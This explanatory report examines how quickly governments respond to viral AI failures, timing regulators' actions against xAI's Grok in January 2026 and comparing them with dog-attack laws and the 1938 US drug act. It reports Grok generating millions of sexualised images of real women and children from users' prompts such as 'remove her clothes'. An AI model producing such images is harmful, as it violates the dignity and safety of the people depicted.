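# What makes governments respond fast to a viral AI failure

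## What counts as a fast response, and how to time it

A viral AI failure is harmful or embarrassing behaviour by an AI product that gets wide attention in the news and on social media within days. Examples include a chatbot editing photographs to undress the people in them, and phone calls to voters that use a cloned voice. Governments sometimes issue an order against the company within days of such a failure, but sometimes they do nothing for years.

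Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew both kinds of reaction. Around the turn of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, about a week after reports of the images had spread widely, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Malaysia blocked it the same weekend, and *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) described the two countries as the first to do so. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for the largest online platforms, opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The case was still pending on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a stress test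 for those rules.

Indonesia restricted the product first and argued with the company afterwards, whereas the Commission started with the argument. Calling one response fast and the other slow is fair only if it is clear which step is being timed.

### The steps a government can take

A statement is the easiest response for a government to make. A minister can call a product disgraceful within hours without obliging anyone to act, so statements are a poor measure of speed.

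A company has to do more when a regulator demands information. Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, says it contacted X about Grok on 5 January and sent legally binding requests about two weeks later (Ofcom, 2026). A company that answers such a request late or incompletely risks a fine. The Commission can send similar requests under the EU's Digital Services Act. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) traces how the Commission moved from requests to formal proceedings in an earlier case against X, and finds the process largely opaque because few of the legal documents are public. Outsiders can usually find out when a request was sent, but they rarely see the reply.

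Opening a formal investigation mostly gives officials further powers and doesn't establish a breach. In the Grok case, the Commission could go on to conduct interviews and inspections, impose temporary orders, accept commitments from X and eventually issue a decision of non-compliance, according to the press release that IT-Online reprinted. Opening proceedings also removes national regulators' powers under the Digital Services Act over the same suspected breach, so under that Act all 27 member states have to wait for the Commission to act.

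An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority issues before its investigation reaches a finding, and legal systems differ greatly over who may issue one. The Commission can issue one itself if X makes no "meaningful adjustments" to its service. Ofcom has to apply to a court, which may order advertisers or payment providers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), that route is reserved for the most serious cases of ongoing non-compliance. In February Ofcom added that it was unlikely to apply for blocks routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression. Indonesia imposed a block within two weeks of the news, which would have been extraordinary in Britain.

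Final decisions take much longer, because the company has a right to reply. Ofcom issues a provisional notice, hears the company and then decides, a process it describes as taking "typically months". The earlier EU case against X gives a fuller benchmark. The Commission sent X a formal request on 12 October 2023 (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*) and opened proceedings 67 days later. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*), 718 days after opening proceedings. A case against Meta also moved slowly, opening in April 2024 and reaching only the provisional stage by December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

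By that standard Canada was very quick. Its privacy commissioner opened a case on Grok on 15 January 2026 and published findings 147 days later in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. But the commissioner cannot issue orders, and the companies then made promises, including quarterly reports and independent audits.

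Passing a new law is often the slowest step, but it can happen before investigations finish. In May 2026, when none of the Grok investigations had finished, *X's Grok deepfakes scandal has seen limber lawmaking eclipse regulatory response* (Figueiredo, 2026) described hurried legislative changes in Britain and the EU. A law also has two relevant dates, when it passes and when its duties take effect. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, but platforms' duties on illegal content took effect only on 17 March 2025. If the Grok images had appeared in 2024, Ofcom could not yet have enforced those duties.

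### Two lags and three possible clocks

Two measures cover most of what matters about how fast a government responds. The first-response lag is the number of days from the first wide news report to the first official step beyond a comment, such as a formal demand for information. The binding-restraint lag is the number of days from the same report to the first order, block or suspension that the company had to obey.

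A compulsory request for documents ends the first-response lag but not the binding-restraint lag, because it leaves the product unchanged. The Canadian findings were damning, but they don't end the binding-restraint lag either. A change that a company makes under pressure ends neither lag. For example, by 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change and continued its investigation, but it had not ordered anything. A long binding-restraint lag therefore does not always mean that the harm went on unchecked.

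The choice of start date matters more than these rulings do. Suppose a company launches a photo editor on 1 March. On 20 April a woman complains to a regulator that strangers have used it to make fake nude images of her, but the regulator does not act. Newspapers report the story on 1 June. The regulator sends the company a formal demand on 4 June, and on 15 June it orders the company to turn the feature off.

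| Clock starts at | Days to first response | Days to binding restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch, 1 March | 95 | 106 |
| First complaint, 20 April | 45 | 56 |
| First wide news report, 1 June | 3 | 14 |

The choice of starting date can reverse a comparison. A second invented product launches on 20 May, reaches the newspapers on 22 May and comes under an order on 15 June. Its regulator looks slower than the first product's when timed from the news coverage (24 days against 14), but faster when timed from launch (26 days against 106).

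Starting the clock when news coverage begins suits a question about how governments react to publicity, and outsiders can usually find the date. It also makes regulators look faster, because it leaves out the six weeks when the woman's complaint went unanswered. Starting the clock at launch would instead measure roughly how long a harm can continue before anybody with power acts.

Even when measured from the start of news coverage, response times are imprecise. Coverage of Grok built up between late December 2025 and early January 2026, according to the full findings of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, so Indonesia's lag could be anywhere from about one week to two. A difference of three or four days between two cases is therefore mostly noise, though the difference between a week and a year is still meaningful.

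### Who can act

An online-safety regulator, such as Ofcom, polices what people encounter on a service. In the EU, the Commission does this for platforms that about 10% of the population visit each month, while national regulators supervise smaller ones (Peers, 2026). A data-protection authority examines whether a company had the right to use people's personal data as it did, which can cover making an image as well as spreading it. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened its own Grok investigation, into both X and xAI, on 3 February. A consumer-protection agency, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. These labels are used loosely. For example, Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of government measures, files Ofcom's case under "consumer protection authority".

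Prosecutors need a crime and evidence that will stand up in court, but they can pursue individuals as well as companies. A licensing body has the strongest position because the company cannot operate without its permission. If a state suspends a driverless-taxi firm's permit, the firm must take its cars off the road. Chatbots generally need no such permit. Some ministries, such as Indonesia's communications ministry, can cut off access to a service themselves. A legislature can change the powers of all these bodies, though it seldom restrains a particular company directly.

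### Four explanations

Political scientists have general theories of how public attention turns into policy. Four narrower explanations are easier to check against dates.

One possible explanation for a fast response is that a law was already in force. An authority with a legal hook, an existing power or offence it can use at once, does not have to wait for parliament. If this explanation is right, binding restraints should come quickly where a hook exists and late or never where none does, however shocking the failure. The Canadian case suggests that the hook must include a power to restrain, since the commissioner had a law and applied it within five months but could not order anything.

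Another explanation is that governments respond faster when children are harmed. If so, two failures under the same law will get faster or slower responses depending on the age of the victims. A fast response may also require an authority with power over the company that can fix the problem, which is not always the company in the headlines. The last explanation is that laws follow a scandal quickly when somebody has already written the bill. This applies only to legislation, so a fast blocking order is not evidence for it.

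These explanations can all be partly true, and a famous case may not help much in telling them apart. In Britain, the Grok affair combined sexual images of children, an Act in force, a regulator with authority over X and a new offence of creating intimate images without consent, due to take effect on 6 February. Yet Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice by 14 October. Perhaps the four together are not enough. Or perhaps X's own changes in January removed the urgency, in which case the lack of a notice is a sign that pressure worked. The British dates fit either reading, so choosing between them requires comparison with other cases.

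### The failures nobody counts

Choosing those cases is hard, since people remember a failure partly because a government acted on it, and lists of incidents seldom include the ones governments ignored. Suppose ten out of a hundred viral failures led to a government order, typically after ten days. A researcher who collected only government orders would conclude that governments typically act in ten days, even though the other ninety failures never led to an order.

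Trackers such as Digital Policy Alert have this problem because each entry begins with something a government did. The problem also undermines tests of what causes governments to respond. If every case on a list involves children, harm to children could be what prompts governments to respond, but the list can't confirm this because it leaves out any failures that hurt children and drew no response.

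Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, describes a case that such a list would miss. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long pictures with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other, to test which face Twitter's algorithm would keep when it cropped them. It kept McConnell both times. The post went viral, other users repeated the test with other faces (some used characters from *The Simpsons*), and Twitter dropped the algorithm. The account mentions no government action. Shaffer Shane attributes the spread to a test that anybody could copy and a screenshot that was easy to read as harm. A failure without those qualities may do more damage and still never go viral, which would exclude it at an earlier stage.

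Two practices make comparisons of response times less misleading. The first is to keep cases where a government has not yet issued an order, and record the lag as "at least" the number of days so far. The second is to compare how several governments responded to the same failure. This holds the failure constant, though it cannot show what happens to failures that every government ignores.

AI incident databases start from the failure, so they may help fill that last gap. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). But it captures incidents that the media reported, so it over-represents high-profile cases. The labels used in the paper sort incidents by cause and type of risk, and don't cover what a government did. Dates also need care, because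 the average reporting delay was 170 days for the 75 self-driving incidents in the paper's analysis.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents, hazards and complementary information. Government responses appear in the text of its entries and also inflate the number of entries. Indonesia's block of Grok produced at least three with almost the same name: the OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026), *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Pornography Concerns* (2026) and *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026). The "Harmful Deepfake Content" entry is dated 7 January, three days before the block. To explain why the event counts as an incident and not merely a hazard, it cites several countries' regulatory responses as evidence that harm had occurred. The Canadian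 findings led to another entry, the OECD's *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026). A count of entries therefore partly counts government reactions, which a researcher would want to keep separate from the incidents themselves.

Self-driving cars are the exception. Every company that tests them on California's public roads has to report its collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also has figures for the miles they drive. Researchers can use these records to find collisions that led to no official action and to calculate how many collisions happen per mile. Abraham and colleagues had no comparable figure for deepfake use, so they estimated it from the number of stars that users had given eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

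## What research on earlier scares found about the speed of regulation

Political scientists have three well-known theories about why shocks such as oil spills, poisonous medicines and dog attacks sometimes changed policy and sometimes changed nothing. These theories are mainly about new laws. The evidence about how fast regulators act when they already have powers comes from a few statistical studies of publicity.

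### Three theories of sudden change

John Kingdon set out the most influential theory in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that run through politics at the same time and mostly independently (Signé 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts and officials work on proposals, and the workable ones survive. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A policy window is the short period when attention, a ready proposal and political support coincide. Usually somebody has to bring these together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they often already have a proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

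Passing a law quickly requires a proposal that already exists, because writing a workable one takes longer than a policy window usually stays open. A problem that arrives without a proposal therefore tends to miss its chance. Later scholars split the window in two. Herweg and colleagues (2015) describe an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, and a later "decision window", in which politicians adopt or reject it. Øvald (2024) argues that the agenda window produces only a commitment and that the bargaining comes later. That account is consistent with a minister promising a law within days and delivering it two years later. Signé also records the standard criticism that Kingdon's framework is so flexible that it is hard to test, since an analyst can find a window behind almost any new law in hindsight.

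Kingdon had used "focusing event" for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019), a political scientist at North Carolina State University, limits the term to sudden, unexpected harm. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. The last condition matters for speed because people who would prefer to keep a problem quiet have no time to act before the public learns of it.

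Birkland's book *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured each event by deaths, damage and the number of people it might affect, then looked for changes in the political agenda over the next two years. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, with its pictures of oiled birds on Alaskan beaches, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on cleaning up spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which did no visible damage, had less concrete results.

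Birkland at first thought that a disaster made policy easier by showing everybody what had gone wrong. By 2019 he had partly withdrawn this claim. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded school programmes. Congress responded with what it could do, which was to pass harsher penalties and spend more on school security. The Constitution limited what it could do about entertainment, local authorities ran the schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control. A shock produces many explanations, but an institution's powers and politics limit which ones it acts on. People who want change also have to hurry, because their opponents only need to wait for attention to fade.

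In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy changes so little. They argued that a "policy monopoly" often controls both how people understand an issue and which institution decides it. While the issue looks technical, a small group can handle it quietly. Change comes when a new understanding of the issue draws in outsiders, who take it to a court, another committee or another level of government. As attention grows, it usually becomes more critical, which draws in still more outsiders. Policy therefore barely changes for long periods and then changes rapidly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium.

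If the theory is right, most failures would lead to no regulation for years and a few would lead to a great deal within months, so an average lag would describe hardly any real cases. The theory is much less useful for predicting when a burst of regulation will come.

In all three theories, public attention is not enough by itself. Kingdon says a government also needs a ready proposal and willing politicians. Birkland says it needs a clear harm and organised groups prepared to exploit it, and Baumgartner and Jones say it needs a way past whoever controls the decision. There is also some direct evidence that the effect of public attention to AI depends on the topic. Schiff (2024), whose results Signé reports, found that public discussion of AI on social media came before attention in the US Congress when it was about economics, but that the public had no such influence when it was about ethics.

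### Dog attacks and the politicians who answered them

Dog attacks are a useful comparison for viral AI failures. They are small events by national standards and much the same in every country, but governments have responded to them very differently.

In early 1991, British newspapers gave heavy coverage to several serious dog attacks on young children, and the government introduced a Dangerous Dogs Bill within four days of the latest attack, according to *Dangerous dogs* (Bleasdale-Hill and Dickinson, 2016). Ministers wanted a new statute even though an 1871 Act already allowed police to seize a dangerous stray and civil courts to order an owner to control a dog or have it destroyed. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 made it a crime to have a dog dangerously out of control in a public place. It also banned pit bull terriers and Japanese tosas, and let ministers add other fighting types by order.

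Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood compared dangerous-dog laws across Western Europe in *Pavlovian Policy Responses to Media Feeding Frenzies?* (2002). The Netherlands, Denmark and Ireland had passed laws against certain types of dog after prominent attacks and heavy press coverage. In 1999, France required owners of certain dogs to register, insure and sterilise them. Lodge and Hood concluded that one small event can force politicians to act, and that a country's institutions shape what they do.

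Two Canadian provinces show how much institutions matter. *Panic Policy Making* (Hunter and Brisbin, 2007) draws on interviews with officials, reporters and campaigners there in 2006. In August 2004, two pit bulls in Toronto attacked the man walking them, and another attacked a man in London, Ontario. Ontario's attorney general decided that month to ban pit bulls and introduced a bill in late October. Most of the 106 witnesses at the hearings opposed it, but the governing party had a large majority and passed it.

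In March 2003, three Rottweilers killed a four-year-old boy in New Brunswick. An opposition member proposed a ban fourteen months later. The governing party held the legislature by a single seat, and its attorney general disliked breed bans. The bill went to a committee and then a task force. In February 2007, nearly four years after the boy's death, the province still had no new law.

The attacks on adults led to a bill in about two months, while no bill passed after the child's death. This counts against the idea that harm to children is enough to bring fast action. The comparison is imperfect, because newspapers and officials in New Brunswick focused on who had been supervising the boy and on the child-welfare service meant to protect him, which drew much of the blame away from the dogs. Ontario's own history may be better evidence. A dog killed a nine-year-old girl there in the 1990s,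 and the inquest into her death made 35 recommendations in 1998, but no ban followed.

Hunter and Brisbin tested a theory of panic in which the press amplifies public fear and a small group of leaders adopts the most readily available remedy. The theory fitted only some of their cases. Guysborough County in Nova Scotia banned pit bulls in 1995 without any local attack or press campaign, mainly because its most senior councillor wanted a ban. The city council in Wheeling, West Virginia, restricted several breeds in 2006 after a Rottweiler knocked a woman over and a pit bull mix killed a pet rabbit. In both places local politicians already wanted to act, and the scare mainly gave them an opportunity. Ontario's ministers also built on earlier work, taking their definition of a pit bull from a by-law that Winnipeg had adopted in 1990.

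### What publicity does to a regulator

Legislators can choose their problems more freely than regulators can. In *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013) studied a regulator that already had enforcement powers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They looked at decisions on warning letters, which tell companies about violations the agency has found, in two enforcement divisions of the FDA's drug centre. They compared how long each decision took with how the press was treating the agency at the time.

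The divisions acted faster when coverage became more critical and slowed down when it became more favourable. The effect appeared only in periods of relatively intense coverage. Nearly all the criticism accused the agency of enforcing too little, so a quick letter was an obvious way to answer it. An agency criticised for being too strict might well react differently.

Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan measured coverage of the regulator, not of the product, so thousands of articles about a chatbot's failure may put little pressure on an agency they don't mention. The amount of time publicity could save also matters. Li (2025), in *Inside Warning Letters*, puts the average gap between an FDA inspection and a warning letter at 124 days. Even if publicity halved that, the letter would take about two months, and it would not itself oblige the company to stop selling anything. In the terms used for Grok,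 the letter could end the first-response lag but not the binding-restraint lag.

Publicity can also slow an agency down. In *Media Attention and Bureaucratic Responsiveness*, Erlich, Berliner and colleagues (2021) used about 150,000 news articles to find bursts of unusual attention to 22 Mexican federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. They then examined how the agencies handled some 500,000 information requests from the public. Because a scandal can bring in many new requests, which would cause delays by itself, they also looked separately at requests already waiting when a burst began and matched them with similar requests to the same agency at other times.

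Coverage of government failures, such as a botched response to a natural disaster, made agencies more responsive to citizens' letters. Coverage of corruption made them less responsive, probably because officials feared what their answers would reveal. Neutral or favourable attention also reduced responsiveness, which Erlich and colleagues attribute to workload. Answering letters differs greatly from restraining a company, so these results apply only loosely to AI regulation. But they do suggest that a small regulator may have less time for its cases during a scandal, at least when nobody is accusing it of failure.

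### The drug bill that waited for a disaster

The 1938 US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the classic case of a tragedy pushing a bill through Congress. Until then, the FDA mostly policed what companies claimed about their ingredients, and companies could sell new drugs without approval, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. After Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, the agency asked for wider powers, including the power to inspect factories, control advertising, ban false claims of cures and regulate cosmetics, according to the FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. Journalists and consumer groups supported the change, but Congress was reluctant. Its committees held hearings on successive versions of the bill in December 1933, in early 1934 and twice in 1935.

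In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine used for common complaints such as sore throats. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths and four and a half years after the first hearing. Whether Congress acted quickly therefore depends on which of those events is used as the starting point.

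Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, traced how the deaths moved the stalled bill. They discuss the case in light of what they call a commonplace among scholars, that new regulation follows a crisis or scandal. In the usual account, a dramatic harm angers the public, and that anger pushes politicians to regulate. This account competes with the view that industries capture the regulation meant to control them. But anger alone would not have supplied the text that Congress had been examining since 1933, or the groups that had been campaigning for it. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a book-length history of the Act, describes a five-year battle between interest groups.

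The deaths seem to have changed the stalled bill as well as helping it pass. The FDA's account of the campaign does not list approval before sale among the main demands, yet people now remember the Act for it. Lawmakers can evidently add a clause to a pending bill in response to the latest disaster. It is harder to tell whether the children's deaths made the difference, because children were about a third of the dead and there is no similar poisoning of adults alone to compare it with.

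Research on past disasters has the same selection problem as lists of AI incidents. Birkland concedes that scholars of focusing events tend to study fields prone to disaster, and so may partly choose their cases by outcome.

### Are fast laws bad laws?

Britain's dog law is the favourite example of critics of rushed legislation. In 2000 Hood called it a synonym for any "unthinking reflex legislative response to media hype", and the charity Dogs Trust has called it probably the worst legislation ever passed.

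Parliament has spent years repairing the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. In 1997 it gave courts more discretion over sentences, stopped requiring them to order the destruction of some dogs, and reopened a register for banned dogs that a court considered safe. Judges had to decide what counted as a "public place", and a case about a shared driveway reached the Court of Appeal. Police chiefs complained in 2012 that ten extremely serious attacks in seven years had happened on private property, where the owners were effectively immune from prosecution. Parliament did not extend the offence of having a dog dangerously out of control to private property until 2014. It kept the ban on certain types of dog, which critics regard as the Act's central mistake.

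Hunter and Brisbin explain how haste might cause such defects. In a panic, few people help draft the rules, they consider only one remedy, and nobody works out who will enforce it or at what cost. The people burdened by the rules get a proper hearing only afterwards, often in court.

But dog laws that passed slowly had similar defects. Bleasdale-Hill and Dickinson point out that the 2014 amendment left the crucial word "dwelling" undefined even after a public consultation. Guysborough County was not rushed by an emergency when it passed its ban, yet in 2006 a judge threw out a prosecution under it because he found its definition of a pit bull too vague. Dangerous dogs may be hard to define however long a legislature takes. The British law was poor and passed quickly, but the record doesn't show that speed caused its defects.

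Defenders of quick action reply that a crisis may be the only time a sound proposal can pass. The drug bill had been before Congress for years, and the oil-spill law had been stuck for fourteen. If legislators had waited for calm, they would have returned to the conditions in which the bills had failed. Opponents of a measure know this, and can call for careful thought as a way to delay until the pressure to act has passed. Birkland gives the example of the US gun lobby, which condemns fast action after shootings but is unlikely to support research into which gun laws work.

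Governments can act fast by passing a proposal that already exists, but that proposal may not be sound. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. According to Birkland, many if not most of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Nobody had checked whether the Act addressed what had gone wrong, and the commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004.

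Asking who examined the text before the crisis, and whether it fits the failure, therefore seems more useful than counting the days between scandal and vote. The objection to haste is also weaker against an interim measure, which an authority can lift when it learns more.

### Predictions for AI cases

The older research sharpens the four explanations for fast action on AI into claims that dates can contradict.

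- Laws that pass within months of a viral AI failure should mostly use text that existed beforehand, whether an earlier bill, another government's law or an amendment to something already under debate. Several good laws drafted from nothing in a few weeks would count heavily against Kingdon.
- Where a regulator has a legal hook, its first-response lag should be shorter when coverage is intense and blames the regulator for inaction. Coverage that blames only the company should have less effect.
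- Faced with the same failure, a government that controls its legislature should pass a law sooner than one whose opponents can block it, as Ontario and New Brunswick did with dogs.
- Harm to a child should not be enough by itself. If it is, failures with child victims should bring quick restraint even where no authority has a suitable power and no bill is waiting.
- Authorities should act on whatever part of a problem they have power over, even if the main cause lies elsewhere, much as Congress paid for school security after Columbine. A regulator of social networks would then restrict the sharing of an AI image and leave the model that made it alone.
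- Repetition could work in either direction. Kingdon thought that two similar disasters close together look like a trend and so attract more attention, while Birkland suspects that very frequent events stop attracting it. A second deepfake scandal within a few months might then bring a faster response than the first, and a tenth might bring hardly any.

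## One failure, many governments: Grok in January 2026

Ontario and New Brunswick responded differently to dog attacks, but the attacks also differed. Grok did much the same harm in many countries within a few days, so the differences in response must come mostly from the governments. India sent X a formal notice on 2 January 2026 and Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, while no US federal agency had taken an official step by 16 January.

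### What the editing feature did

X gave its users the feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to someone else's posted photograph, mention Grok's account and type an instruction. Typical instructions were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to the Irish news site The Journal. Grok's account then posted the altered picture publicly, where anyone, including the woman in it, could see it.

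People mostly called on Grok under other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 messages that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for the research group AI Forensics. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, someone else had written the original post. These figures describe how people used Grok in general, since only some of the messages (at least a quarter) asked for pictures.

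Demand jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

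### How many of the images were sexual

The New York Times took its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Conger and colleagues then ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from the first week of January. One model identified images containing women and the other identified sexual images, and people checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million of the nine-day total.

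The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced just over three million sexualized images in the 11 days to 8 January. It used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from that period. The tool flagged 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, and the Center applied that share to its estimate of 4.6 million images in all, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center counted images of men and children as well as women, and it treated underwear and swimwear as sexual.

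Bouchaud had used Google's Gemini model to classify 20,000 images from an earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. In 53% of them, people were classified as wearing minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. A manual check of 100 images gave about the same proportions.

These estimates agree more closely than their headline numbers do. The Center estimated that almost two million images were of women, a little over 40% of its total. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, or about 43% of all the images. Both shares are close to the Times's 41%. The agreement also makes the Center's history with Musk less worrying. He sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X and is appealing the case's dismissal.

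However, none of the three measured consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not consider users' prompts, so its figure includes both altered photographs of real women and images Grok generated from text alone. The number of real people who appear in these images is unknown.

The totals also came too late to influence the first government decisions. The Times published them on 22 January, 12 days after Indonesia blocked Grok. Until then, officials had much smaller counts. Reuters had found 102 attempts to undress people in ten minutes on 2 January, according to the Kompas article *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia* (Ashri, 2026). The detection company Copyleaks had estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok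 brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Examples that anybody could see on X were evidently enough to make governments act.

### The order in which governments acted

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) logs regulators' responses country by country until 16 January. It opens with a Reuters report from 3 January about a "flood of nearly nude images of real people", which is a convenient point from which to measure response times.

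| Government | Date | Authority | Legal hook | Step | Days from 3 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Information Technology Act 2000 and rules of 2021 | Notice with a 72-hour deadline | −1 |
| France | 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Investigation | −1 |
| Malaysia | 3 January | Communications and Multimedia Commission | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | First notice demanding safeguards | 0 |
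| | 11 January | Same | Same | Block | 8 |
| UK | 5 January | Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Urgent contact with a deadline | 2 |
| | 12 January | Same | Same | Formal investigation | 9 |
| EU | 8 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Order to keep documents | 5 |
| | 26 January | Same | Same | Formal investigation | 23 |
| Indonesia | 10 January | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, article 9 | Block | 7 |
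| California | 14 January | Attorney General | State law | Investigation | 11 |
| Canada | 15 January | Privacy Commissioner | Federal privacy law | Existing case on X widened to xAI | 12 |
| Philippines | 15 January | Department of Information and Communications Technology | Cybercrime law | Ban announced | 12 |
| Brazil | 20 January | Prosecutors, consumer secretariat and data-protection agency | Consumer, data-protection and child-protection law | Joint recommendation | 17 |
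| | 11 February | Same | Same | Order, with a threat of daily fines | 39 |
| Australia | By 16 January | eSafety Commissioner | Online-safety powers | Investigation | At most 13 |
| US federal | None by 16 January | None | Laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images | None | At least 13 |

India's IT ministry issued its notice to X on 2 January 2026. News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026), from the state broadcaster, reported at 9:57 pm that day that the ministry had issued it. The notice itself also carries that date, according to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026). Hendrix and Jahangir appear to put the notice on 3 January, following a newspaper.

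India and France have negative lags because both acted a day before the Reuters report. The pictures had already been spreading for days, French lawmakers had complained to prosecutors, and India's ministry said it had received reports from members of parliament and others. Measuring from the feature's launch instead would add five days to every lag and leave the order unchanged.

Most authorities that already policed online content took a first step within five days. The privacy commissioner in Canada and the attorney general in California took 11 or 12 days. Indonesia may have responded sooner than the seven days counted here. VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X* reports that an initial search by the ministry found no adequate rules in Grok against making pornography from photographs. The official it quotes promised to follow up but did not mention a block, so he was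 probably speaking before the block began.

Political pressure may have sped up Ofcom's investigation, much as critical coverage sped up the FDA's warning letters. On 9 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she expected an update in "days, not weeks", and Ofcom opened its investigation three days later. But on 5 January Ofcom had already given X until 9 January to explain itself, so it may have kept to its own timetable.

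The notices from India and Malaysia are hard to classify. India's ministry told X to remove unlawful images without delay and to review how Grok handled instructions and images. If X failed to comply, it could lose its safe harbour, which protects a platform from liability for what its users post. On a strict reading, that could count as a binding restraint on day −1, although X could keep the editing tool running while it wrote its reply. Indonesia's block, on day 7, was the first measure to cut off users' access to Grok.

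Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its regulator's first notice. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent notices on 3 and 8 January, and X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the regulator objected that the replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images and ignored the risks in the tool's design. Two days after the second reply, it blocked Grok as a preventive measure while the legal process continued, so it did not have to finish an investigation first.

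### What X changed, and when

X made concessions in stages. On 2 January the Grok account posted a promise to fix lapses in Grok's safeguards. Late on 8 January X restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI photos* (2026). Conger and colleagues found that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but it did not cover Grok's own app and website.

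By then X had heard from India, Malaysia and Britain, and the Commission had ordered it that same day to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. No country had yet blocked anything, so a block cannot have caused this first concession, though the fear of one might have. Blocks followed two and three days later despite the concession.

X went further on 14 January, saying it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reported that this applied to paying subscribers too. In the six days since X's first change, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its investigation and Malaysia had announced legal action. California's governor called for an investigation on the same day as X's announcement. Too much happened in those six days to credit any one government with X's second change.

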